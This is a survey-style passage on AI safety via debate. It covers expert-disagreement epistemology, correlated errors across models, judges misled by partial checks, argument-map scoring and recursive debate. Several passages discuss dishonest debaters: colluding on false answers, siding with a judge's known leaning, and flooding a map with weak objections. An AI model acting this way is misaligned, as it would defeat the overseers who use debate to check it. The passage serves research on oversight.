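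Debate is therefore the better choice when the trial shows that the judge checks objections and gains from them. Disagreement resolution makes more sense for a judge who would otherwise be guessing, if the overseer has good reason to trust the consultants. The paper assumes that the consultants follow their instructions and reason honestly, and it describes both procedures as similarly vulnerable if they do not. Disagreement resolution looks more vulnerable in one respect, because if two dishonest systems agree on a false answer, a judge like GPT-4o-mini will almost certainly accept it. In a debate, a system that can win by exposing the other has a reason not to collude.

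## Weighing two opposed cases

A judge who cannot check the claims in a debate can still ask which debater is more likely to be right. Laypeople do much the same when two doctors or two expert witnesses disagree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what evidence laypeople can use to choose between experts, and later philosophers have mostly built on his answer.

### Goldman's two-expert problem

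Goldman's layperson hears two people who both claim expertise give incompatible answers. The layperson has no opinions about the field worth relying on and will not become an expert before the decision is due. A juror is in a similar position when two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for comparable evidence about experts and lists five sources:

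1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments of the two experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Arguments are hard for a layperson to use because much of what an expert asserts is something the layperson cannot establish as true. Goldman calls such statements *esoteric*, and those the layperson can establish *exoteric*. An argument gives *direct* justification if the layperson has good reason to believe its premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Otherwise it may still give *indirect* justification, where the layperson infers from the way the two experts argue that one of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

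Goldman calls the main sign for such an inference *dialectical superiority*. An expert shows it when she offers a rebuttal to everything her opponent puts forward and he never manages to rebut her evidence. A layperson can't tell whether her rebuttals are correct, but the pattern suggests that she has more information or better methods. Goldman considers this sign fallible.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares the gap between some AI systems and their users to the gap between experts and laypeople, partly because users, like laypeople, often cannot follow the reasoning. The comparison fits the judge well but the debaters less well, because they may be two copies of one model, and most of Goldman's sources of evidence depend on the experts being different people.

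### What a good argument indicates

Goldman lists quick, smooth replies as another sign of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) extends the warning to dialectical superiority as a whole. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. His example is the public argument over climate change, where industry advocates have a polished reply to everything.

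Language models make this problem worse, since two copies of a model write equally quickly and fluently whichever side they are on. A model that has learned to win debates will also reply to every objection, so the judge has to check whether each reply answers the objection. A judge can sometimes do this without expertise. In the number puzzle described earlier, anyone could see that one debater never produced the equation its answer required.

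*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust polished arguments. Four models debated 145 moral and other contested questions. The researchers had first asked each model for its own position several times, in different wordings, and dropped any question on which a model's position changed. The debaters won more often when they defended their own position. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's position, it rated the opposing arguments as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment concerns the positions a model consistently gives, not whether they are true. Still, it shows that a model can write a better case against its own position than for it.

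### Agreement between models

It seems natural to side with the answer that more experts support. Goldman objects that a guru's opinion gains nothing from a thousand followers who repeat whatever the guru says. He proves the point with Bayes' rule. If X and Y both assert a claim H, the strength of their joint testimony is

If X and Y both assert H, the combined likelihood ratio for H is [P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to assert H if H is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X asserts H.

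The first factor measures the evidence from X's claim alone, and the second measures what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the second factor equals 1 and Y adds nothing, however reliable Y is.

In an invented example, a model asserts a claim 80 percent of the time when the claim is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. A judge who starts out 50 percent confident in the claim should move to 80 percent on hearing the model assert it, and to 94 percent if an equally reliable, independent model also asserts it. If the second model instead follows the first in 95 percent of cases where the claim is true and 85 percent where it is false, its agreement should raise the judge's confidence only from 80 to about 82 percent. A copy of the first model that always agrees with it leaves the judge at 80 percent.

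The philosopher Zach Barnett offers a simple test of whether agreement adds evidence. If one could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them alone. Agreement between copies of a model is not perfectly predictable, because their answers usually involve some randomness. When they agree, the judge learns that the model gives this answer consistently, which it would also do if it were consistently mistaken.

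*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and argues that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Dependence might be harmless among people, since a follower may have chosen the guru for good reasons, and that choice is then some evidence of the guru's reliability. This defence does not apply to a copy of a model, because the copy made no such choice.

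Models from different companies also share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match about 33 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on over 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

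Forecasts follow the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A probability is therefore only slightly better supported when two models give it than when one does.

An overseer can measure the overlap in two models' errors on known-answer questions, but the result depends on the denominator. Suppose each model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, with 20 in common, and they give the same wrong answer on 16 of those 20. They match on 80 percent of their joint errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which is 40 here, so the figure is 40 percent. The second measure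 is more useful for choosing a pair of debaters, because its denominator includes the questions on which one model could have corrected the other.

In a debate, shared errors are most dangerous in the claims that nobody disputes. Levy notes that judging between two experts may take less expertise than answering the question, partly because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree on. But if both debaters have the same misconception, neither will challenge it, and the judge will build on it too. Goldman argues that agreement does count as evidence when the second expert looks for flaws in the first expert's reasons before accepting them. A critic can provide this kind of agreement only if it recognises errors that the proposer misses.

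A judge who consults several models can also easily misread their disagreement. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that adding advisers makes disagreement more frequent even as the majority becomes more reliable. If each adviser is independently right 80 percent of the time, three advisers disagree on 48 percent of yes-or-no questions and their majority is right on 90 percent. Five disagree on 67 percent, and their majority is right on 94 percent. A lone dissenter on a large panel is therefore little cause for alarm. The dissenter deserves more attention if the models share most of their errors, because the majority may then amount to little more than one opinion.

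### Credentials, interests and track records

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a degree is a benchmark score or a rating from another model. Levy objects that relying on credentials requires a layperson to decide which assessors to trust, and the same problem arises when the assessor is another AI model. If the two debaters are copies of the same model, they also have identical scores, so credentials cannot favour either.

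A person's interests can be strong evidence about whether to trust their claims. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. But two debaters on assigned sides have the same interest in winning. A debater's choice of side could be informative when it is free to choose, and Carro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by telling each model that the judge leaned against the model's own position. The models tended to defend the side the judge favoured. An overseer who wants a debater's choice to count as evidence should therefore keep the judge's opinions out of the debater's instructions.

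Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because a claim that laypeople cannot check now can become one they can check later. In 2001 a layperson could not say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge. An overseer can build a similar record for a model in an afternoon by asking it questions with known answers.

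Such a record is less useful for choosing between debaters. Two copies of a model share one record, and a record of answering freely is weak evidence about a system assigned an answer to defend. Levy also points out that success is visible only in some tasks. New brake pads that work show that a mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a program that passes its tests shows that a model can write code, but not that the model was right to call the previous version unsafe. A record in the same role would be more useful, such as how often a critic's objections have proved correct.

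The judge has only the arguments to go on when two copies of the same model argue assigned sides, but has other evidence too when different models choose their own answers.

Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria can only extend trust a person already has. A layperson would need the expertise they lack to decide whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether funding has distorted it. This seems right about public controversies, where one side may be working to make every test inconclusive. An overseer of AI debates is somewhat better placed, because it can control what the debaters know and measure how often they make the same mistake. But an overseer that relies on those measurements for a question nobody can check is still extending trust in Levy's sense, although from a measured record instead of a reputation.

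### What the second case adds

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a judge can gain from hearing both sides. Suppose a case for the true answer convinces the judge with probability 0.9 and a case for the false answer does so with probability 0.7, independently of each other. Before hearing either case, the judge gives each answer a 50 percent chance of being true.

If the judge hears one case and finds it convincing, the probability that it is true is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent. An unconvincing case is more informative, since the probability drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. A judge who accepts every convincing case and rejects the others will be right 60 percent of the time.

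The judge now hears both cases and tosses a coin if both or neither are convincing. The first row of the table shows the result.

| | Only the true case convinces | Only the false case convinces | Both | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal (0.9 and 0.7) | 27% | 7% | 63% | 3% | 60% |
| Rebuttal weakens the false case (0.9 and 0.4) | 54% | 4% | 36% | 6% | 75% |
| Rebuttal weakens both equally (0.6 and 0.4) | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% | 60% |

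Accuracy is still 60 percent, because the judge usually finds both cases convincing and has to guess. It rises to 75 percent if rebuttal makes the false case less convincing, cutting its probability from 0.7 to 0.4. If a is the probability that the true case convinces and b the probability that the false one does, accuracy is

½ + (a − b)/2,

for one case or for two. The formula holds even if the two cases do not convince independently. A second speech therefore helps only if it widens the gap between a and b, which means refuting the false case more effectively than the true one.

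The last row shows that rebuttal can fail to do this. False objections can weaken a true case, and *VeRA* (2026) gives examples from mathematics. Its debate system assessed 195 proposed answers to 58 problems and rejected an average of 21 correct answers per run, some of them because the arguing systems had raised incorrect mathematical objections. A single GPT-5.2 judge rejected more correct answers, about 28, and accepted about 25 wrong ones, compared with an average of 3 per run for the debate system. Debate therefore reduced both kinds of error, but some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the debates used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one.

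Refutation doesn't require a long exchange. As Elasky and colleagues found, a single critique can be enough if the judge checks it.

### When a few checks make verdicts worse

Judges can sometimes verify a few claims even if they cannot verify the whole case. In April 2026, a researcher reported in a forum post that this partial checking can hurt their judgment rather than help it.

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, including their governments, history and unsolved problems, and prepared 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, then debated each question for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. Before deciding, the judge could ask another copy of the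 larger model whether the description supported particular assertions. This checker could read the description and reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

With three debates per question, there were 318 verdicts for each combination of judge and number of checks, except in the last row. Each figure is the percentage of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
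|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | – |

With two checks, the larger judge made 30 errors instead of 6. The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them, and found two causes. In about 60 percent of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked the checker about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker had wrongly called it false. In about 80 percent of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The checker correctly confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer.

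A better checker might remove much of the larger judge's problem. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The checker answered "no", but the right answer was "not addressed", because the description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed.

The second cause would remain even if the checker were perfect. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. For example, suppose a conference organiser must decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails at least 1 time in J. Asking about a fact that is true whichever answer is right has no chance of exposing the wrong answer, so it gives no more evidence than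 a blind follower's agreement.

According to the paper, each further check also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements and one conflict. Five random checks find the conflict about 23 percent of the time. But if the organiser wrongly reports a conflict on 5 percent of checks, five checks will also reject a schedule with no conflicts about 23 percent of the time, which can cancel out the benefit of checking.

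The forum experiment is small, and its debaters and judges were weak by 2026 standards. The larger judge was also right in 98 percent of debates without any checks, so the checks could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. The zero in the last row means little, because a judge with an error rate of 1.9 percent would make no mistakes in 39 debates almost half the time. The experiment does establish that judges can misuse accurate information, but nobody has yet shown how often stronger judges would do so.

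### A working order for the judge

The following order is meant to avoid both errors and to direct attention to refutation.

1. Write down the disputed point in one sentence.
2. List what each side left unanswered, counting only points it had a chance to answer.
3. Set aside claims that would be just as likely to be true if the other side were right.
4. Spend any checks on the remaining claim that would change the verdict.

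*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI feedback, keeps the disputed point fixed by telling the judge to decide only whether one debater's original final answer is correct, and to ignore persuasive language. The judge must also count the answer as incorrect if that debater relies on an advanced result from elsewhere without proving it, since the debater may have invented the result. This rule will reject some correct answers, but it keeps an uncheckable citation from settling the dispute.

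For the second step, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives its judge useful instructions to ask for specific evidence behind key claims, probe inconsistencies and compare the opposing evidence. But the same instructions define the task as finding "the more convincing case", which is a poor definition because a false case can be more convincing than a true one. A human judge can also return to the written point of dispute when a prior opinion starts to influence their reading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues discuss this bias in *Confirmation Bias*.

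One of the fictional debates shows how the steps work. The debaters argued over whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Compact relative to its rival, the Confederacy. The honest debater said it had strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron and by the sixth year produced more iron than it had ever produced bronze, while the Confederacy lost 60 percent of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater replied that iron was an inferior and costly substitute, that the Confederacy still controlled the mountain passes, and that its loss of tolls was temporary.

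The dispute is about the Compact's position relative to the Confederacy, so a long argument about the merits of iron and bronze can settle only part of it. The dishonest debater accepted that the Confederacy had lost revenue and called the loss temporary, but offered nothing to show that the revenue came back. The honest debater had not yet had a chance to respond to that claim, so its silence should not count against it.

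The judge should set aside the claim about the passes, because the Confederacy could have kept them and still lost most of its trade. Confirming the claim would therefore hardly favour either answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a checker is right 90 percent of the time. If a claim has a 90 percent chance of being true under the first answer and 20 percent under the second, a "yes" from the checker raises the judge's confidence in the first answer from 50 to 76 percent. If the chance is 90 percent under both, a "yes" leaves that confidence at 50 percent.

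A judge who can check only one claim would do best to check whether the Confederacy's toll revenue recovered, because the dishonest debater's reply depends on it and neither side has given evidence. The honest debater also said that the Compact had imported iron before the blockade, which fits badly with its earlier reliance on bronze. A judge who checked that statement might well find it false and turn against the right side, even though the answer does not depend on it.

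The judge should also ask the checker about one claim at a time. "The loss was temporary and did not affect the balance of power" contains two claims, and a "no" would not show which was false. If the checker answers "not addressed", the judge should treat that as a gap in the evidence. If an answer is surprising, it is better to ask the debater who made the claim for the passage that supports it than to ask the same checker again in the same words, because the checker will probably repeat any mistake.

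## Mapping and scoring claims and rebuttals

In a long debate, a judge can easily lose track of which objections have been answered. One remedy is an *argument map*, which shows each case as separate claims, with an arrow wherever one claim supports or attacks another. Fixed rules are then used to calculate which claims stand, even if the judge cannot tell whether any of them is true. Language models can now draw and score these maps.

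### Which claims survive

The standard theory comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. The content of the arguments plays no part. Take three invented claims:

- A: The bridge is safe to reopen.
- B: A photograph shows a crack in one of its main girders.
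- C: The photograph dates from before the girder's replacement.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The judge first accepts every claim that nothing attacks, here only C. The judge then accepts any claim if accepted claims attack all of its attackers. This adds A, because C attacks B, A's only attacker. Another round adds nothing, so the procedure stops with A and C. The judge would have rejected A if the debate had ended with the photograph, but C *reinstates* it. Dung calls the final set the *grounded extension*, the most cautious of several sets that the theory defines.

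C stands only because nobody answered it. If the other debater adds that the girder was never replaced, B stands again and A falls. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". A map shows the judge which attacks nobody has answered, but it also favors a debater who makes a false claim in the final speech, when nobody can reply.

The cautious procedure can also lead the judge to accept no arguments at all. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not, because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so the judge accepts neither. The same happens when two debaters merely contradict each other.

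A third argument can break such a tie. Dung imagines two people from countries at war. Each says the other's government is blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise his own. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. Nobody answers this argument, so the first speaker wins, whether or not the claim is true.

### Graded scores

In Dung's theory, a weak objection defeats a claim as completely as a decisive one. Graded methods instead give each claim a starting score between 0 and 1, then raise it for each supporting argument and lower it for each attacking one. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses one such method, DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate).

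A claim with no supporters or attackers keeps its starting score. For any other claim, the method first combines the strengths of its attackers, a₁ to aₙ, into one number:

a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ).

It combines the supporters into a number s in the same way, and either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. A claim with starting score v then ends at

v − v(a − s) if a is larger than s, and

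v + (1 − v)(s − a) otherwise.

The stronger side pulls the claim towards 0 or 1, and the margin between the sides sets how far.

Suppose the claim that the bridge is safe starts at 0.5. A successful load test supports it at 0.6, and the photograph attacks it at 0.8. The reply about the photograph's date attacks the photograph at 0.7.

| | Photograph | Load test | Bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
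| Before the reply | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40 |
| After the reply | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68 |

If the judge accepts anything above 0.5, the reply reverses the verdict. The photograph keeps a little of its force, whereas it would have none in Dung's theory.

### Accuracy of AI-built maps

Freedman and colleagues automate the whole process by having a language model write one argument for a claim and one against it, then rate each from 0 to 100 percent. The formulas then use these ratings to calculate the claim's score. A deeper version adds a supporting argument and an opposing argument for each of the first two. In tests with seven models, this worked about as well as asking the model to reason step by step, but generally only when the claim's starting score was the model's own estimate of its truth instead of 0.5.

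In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence when they merged the arguments of three small models into one map. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scored the arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true.

| | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without a map | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
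| Map, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| Map, claim starts at GPT-4o mini's estimate | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

The maps did well only when the scorer also gave its own opinion of the answer. Across all versions of the map, including that opinion added about 13 points. The second row is closer to the situation of a judge with no informed opinion, although better arguments than these small models wrote might raise that row's score.

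Ng and colleagues also compared maps with debates that GPT-4o mini judged. When Llama and Phi debated the claims about misconceptions, the judge was right in 82 to 84 percent of debates if Llama defended the truth, but in only 59 to 68 percent if Phi did. An overseer doesn't know which debater has the true side, so the fairest figure for debate is the average, about 74 percent. The map, which included GPT-4o mini's opinion of the claim, did clearly better in this case, at about 82 percent.

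#### Maps of human debates

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used newer models to predict the outcomes of real debates. Its 2,186 yes-or-no questions included whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, which side of a public debate gained more audience support, and what Wikipedia editors decided to do with an article.

| Method | Correct (%) |
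|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the debate and answers | 74.4 |
| Decision model answers | 77.0 |
| Freedman and colleagues' method, one level of arguments | 65.7 |
| Freedman and colleagues' method, two levels | 64.6 |
| Han and colleagues' map, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Han and colleagues' map, claim starts at the decision model's estimate | 78.4 |

A decision model returns a score for each possible answer instead of writing text. The best map beat it by 1.4 points, or about 31 questions. Where the decision model was at least 80 percent confident, the map corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The map helped most where the decision model was undecided.

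Han and colleagues made two main changes to the earlier method. They had the model write arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, and they scored the truth of an argument separately from its relevance to the claim it targets. An attack with strength 0.8 and relevance 0.25 counts as only 0.2. Combining the two scores into one lowered performance by 1.7 points. Separate scores also guard against the true but irrelevant statements that misled judges in the experiment with fictional continents.

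The formula also used the map better than a language model did. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the same arguments and gave its own verdict, it was right 73.9 percent of the time. Also giving it the arrows, the scores and the decision model's estimate raised this to 75.1 percent, but the formula was right 78.4 percent of the time.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, had already found that models do not reproduce this arithmetic by themselves. Four older models ranked the arguments in a debate by strength without seeing a map, and the researchers compared the rankings with those from QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD. On short debates from an online encyclopedia, the average correlation was 0.11 with plain instructions and 0.46 with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement was weaker in long debates. Every argument in these maps had the same starting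 score of 0.5, so the study cannot show whether the models or the formula ranked the arguments better.

The accuracy figures for human debates measure truth less well than they appear to, because most of the answer keys record who won, and a false argument can win. A map that predicts the audience's verdict may only reflect what persuades people.

#### Maps of conflicting evidence

Han and colleagues also used Dung's theory to check facts. Each passage from the web becomes an argument, and when two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. A language model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the passages that survive the attacks.

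One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article beneath it said that vomiting had caused the tear. The decision model gave the article a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article defeated the headline. The language model, which had wrongly answered "yes" from the passages alone, now answered "no".

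The overall gain was small. On CONFACT, a collection of questions on which sources conflict, accuracy rose from 78.2 percent when the model was given only ten passages to 80.3 percent when it was also given the scores and the list of surviving passages. Adding the list without the scores lowered accuracy to 76.7 percent. Every passage survived in 73 percent of the questions, so the list could not help the model choose between them. ArgRAG, an earlier graded scoring method that starts every passage at 0.5, was right on only 68.7 percent of the same questions.

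### Judging one claim at a time

A judge can also assess each claim, or each item of a rubric (a list of criteria), separately without drawing arrows between them. One reason to do so is the *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises the rating of every part. The AI judges in the main experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) assess one criterion at a time.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges that looked for errors in the work of research agents. The judges detected errors more accurately when they examined a single step or passage than when they assessed the work as a whole. This held across models, with or without a rubric. The rubric helped most when the judge was strong enough to apply it reliably.

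Checking an answer claim by claim can miss what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a correct reference text and answers that covered only half of it. When the judges split the answer into claims and checked each one, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 55.5 percent of these answers as incomplete and GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent. When they split the reference into claims and looked for each in the answer, the figures were 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87 percent for GPT-4.1. Checking the answer's own claims worked well for misconceptions, which contradict the reference directly.

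These incomplete answers were artificial. On a sample of 60 answers that the author labelled by a looser standard, checking each answer's claims worked better than judging the answer as a whole. A debate judge also has no reference text, but a list of the points each side left unanswered can partly replace one. The map will still omit any consideration that neither debater raises.

### Where the starting scores come from

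The most serious objection to graded maps is that someone has to supply the starting scores. If the judge could not check the photograph of the girder, the starting score of 0.8 is only an impression, and the formulas turn it into a verdict that looks precise.

Judges' impressions are easy to manipulate. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges were about 13 points less likely, on average, to reject a wrong answer when it came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had no larger effect than plain ones. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges also sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 trials. They had written down their reasons, but no type of reason protected them from the bias. Scoring each claim in writing may not protect them either.

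More elaborate scoring has not solved the problem. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking a model for its confidence with three methods that generate several texts and measure how well they agree. Asking was best in 25 of 36 settings and not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. The choice of method still mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o mini and claims about misconceptions that started at 0.5, maps were right 74.8 percent of the time when the scores came from asking the model, but only 51.2 percent of the time, close to chance, with the worst alternative.

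An overseer can take the scores from a model other than the one making the arguments, after testing it on questions with known answers. This is better than giving every claim the same score, which favours whichever side makes more claims and had discouraging results in ArgRAG. Ng and colleagues used an outside scorer partly to reduce the bias of models that rate their own arguments. The judge then has to trust the scorer, but can base that trust on its test results.

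### When weak attacks add up

Under DF-QuAD, many weak objections can outweigh one good argument, so a debater who cannot find a strong objection could still win by listing weak ones. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter at 0.8 and five attackers at 0.3 each. The attackers have a combined strength of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, so the claim ends at 0.48 and the judge rejects it.

Adding up objections is sometimes correct. If each score is the probability that an objection is valid, and the objections are independent, the formula gives the probability that at least one is valid. Five separate doubts about a bridge may well be a good reason to keep it closed. But five versions of the same doubt should count as one, just as agreement between copies of a model adds no evidence. If the five were merged into a single attack at 0.3, the claim would score 0.75.

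Ng and colleagues used a program to merge arguments from different models by comparing their meanings. Accuracy was 0.8 points lower on average with merging. But their tests gave the models no incentive to flood the map with arguments, and the models could attach at most three arguments to any claim. Merging might be more useful against a debater that has such an incentive.

Changing the formula may make things worse. The main alternative, *quadratic energy*, subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' total strength. In the example above, this lowers the claim's strength to 0.34.

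A simpler option is to limit the number of arguments each side can make. Without a limit, a debater could make more objections than its opponent has room to answer. This matters most under rules like those in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), which require a reply to every major argument and count unanswered ones as conceded. The paper also used an AI jury, but its main findings do not rely on the jury's verdicts because there were no human experts to check them.

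### Contesting a verdict

Unlike a judge's overall impression, a map shows an objector what to dispute. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's score, and raising one on the other side can never raise it. An argument is on the claim's side if an even number of attacks lie between them. The reply about the photograph's date is two attacks away from the claim, so it counts in the bridge's favour.

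In one example, the system rejected a true claim because of an attack it scored at 0.9. A user noticed that the attack rested on a fallacy and lowered its score to 0.5, which corrected the verdict. The proof guarantees that a correction will not move the claim's score in the opposite direction from the one the user intended, but it doesn't guarantee that the user is right. A dishonest debater can also dispute a sound score.

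A judge can also use the formulas to check how large an error in the scores would change the verdict. In the bridge example, the claim stays above 0.5 as long as the reply about the photograph scores more than 0.25, so the verdict is the same whether that reply should score 0.7 or 0.5. But several small errors can combine to change it. If the load test should score 0.4, the photograph 0.9 and the reply 0.5, the claim drops to 0.475.

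Some verdicts have much less room for error. Han and colleagues analysed a public debate won by the side in favour of accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The decision model gave that outcome a score of 0.385, and the map raised it to 0.526. Without two rebuttals, the score would have been 0.492, low enough to reverse the verdict. In a case like this, the judge would do better to examine those two rebuttals than to rely on the total score.

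## Narrowing a dispute to one step the judge can check

An argument map still requires someone to score every claim. *Recursive debate* avoids this by having the two sides search for one small claim that settles their dispute. One side breaks its answer into parts, and the other picks a part it disputes. They repeat this on the disputed part until they reach a claim the judge can decide.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob objects, and in each round Alice has to split the disputed count in two.

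| Round | Disputed claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, and 1 from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, and 1 from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, and 10 is not | 9 |

The judge now only has to decide whether 9 is prime. 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. The judge has checked some additions but has not counted any primes.

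Splitting the count differently would not have helped Alice. Her two parts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one part is wrong too, and Bob can choose a wrong part at each split. If she had correctly claimed six, she could have given the true count for every part, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement whichever parts he chose.

A long calculation works the same way if each step starts from the result of the one before. Alice states the result after 1,024 steps and the result after 512. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice then states the result at the midpoint of that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds only one step is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge checks it. A calculation a thousand times longer needs only about ten more rounds.

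The debaters can also use fewer rounds and longer statements. If Alice gives the result after every 32nd step, Bob can pick one of 32 stretches. She then writes out the 32 steps in that stretch and he picks one, so the dispute takes two rounds instead of ten.

Alice has to commit to each intermediate result before Bob chooses which one to check, or she could move the error after seeing his choice. Commitment helped the honest side in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. With six pixels revealed, the honest side won 88.9 percent of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when the liar could win with any wrong digit.

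### The PSPACE result

The main theorem about debate uses two terms from the theory of computation. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length n of the question, such as n² or n³. This is the usual rough standard for practical computation. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

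A computation that uses little memory can still take a very long time. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it has to repeat one. Problems in PSPACE include finding perfect play in a game such as Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer in a polynomial number of statements. Without debaters, such a judge can solve only problems in P. Most computer scientists believe that P is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

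Halving shows why the theorem is plausible. If Alice and Bob disagree about the outcome of a computation with 100 bits of memory, they need at most 100 rounds to narrow the dispute to a single step. In each round Alice writes down one 100-bit state of the machine, so the judge reads roughly 10,000 bits about a computation of up to 10³⁰ steps.

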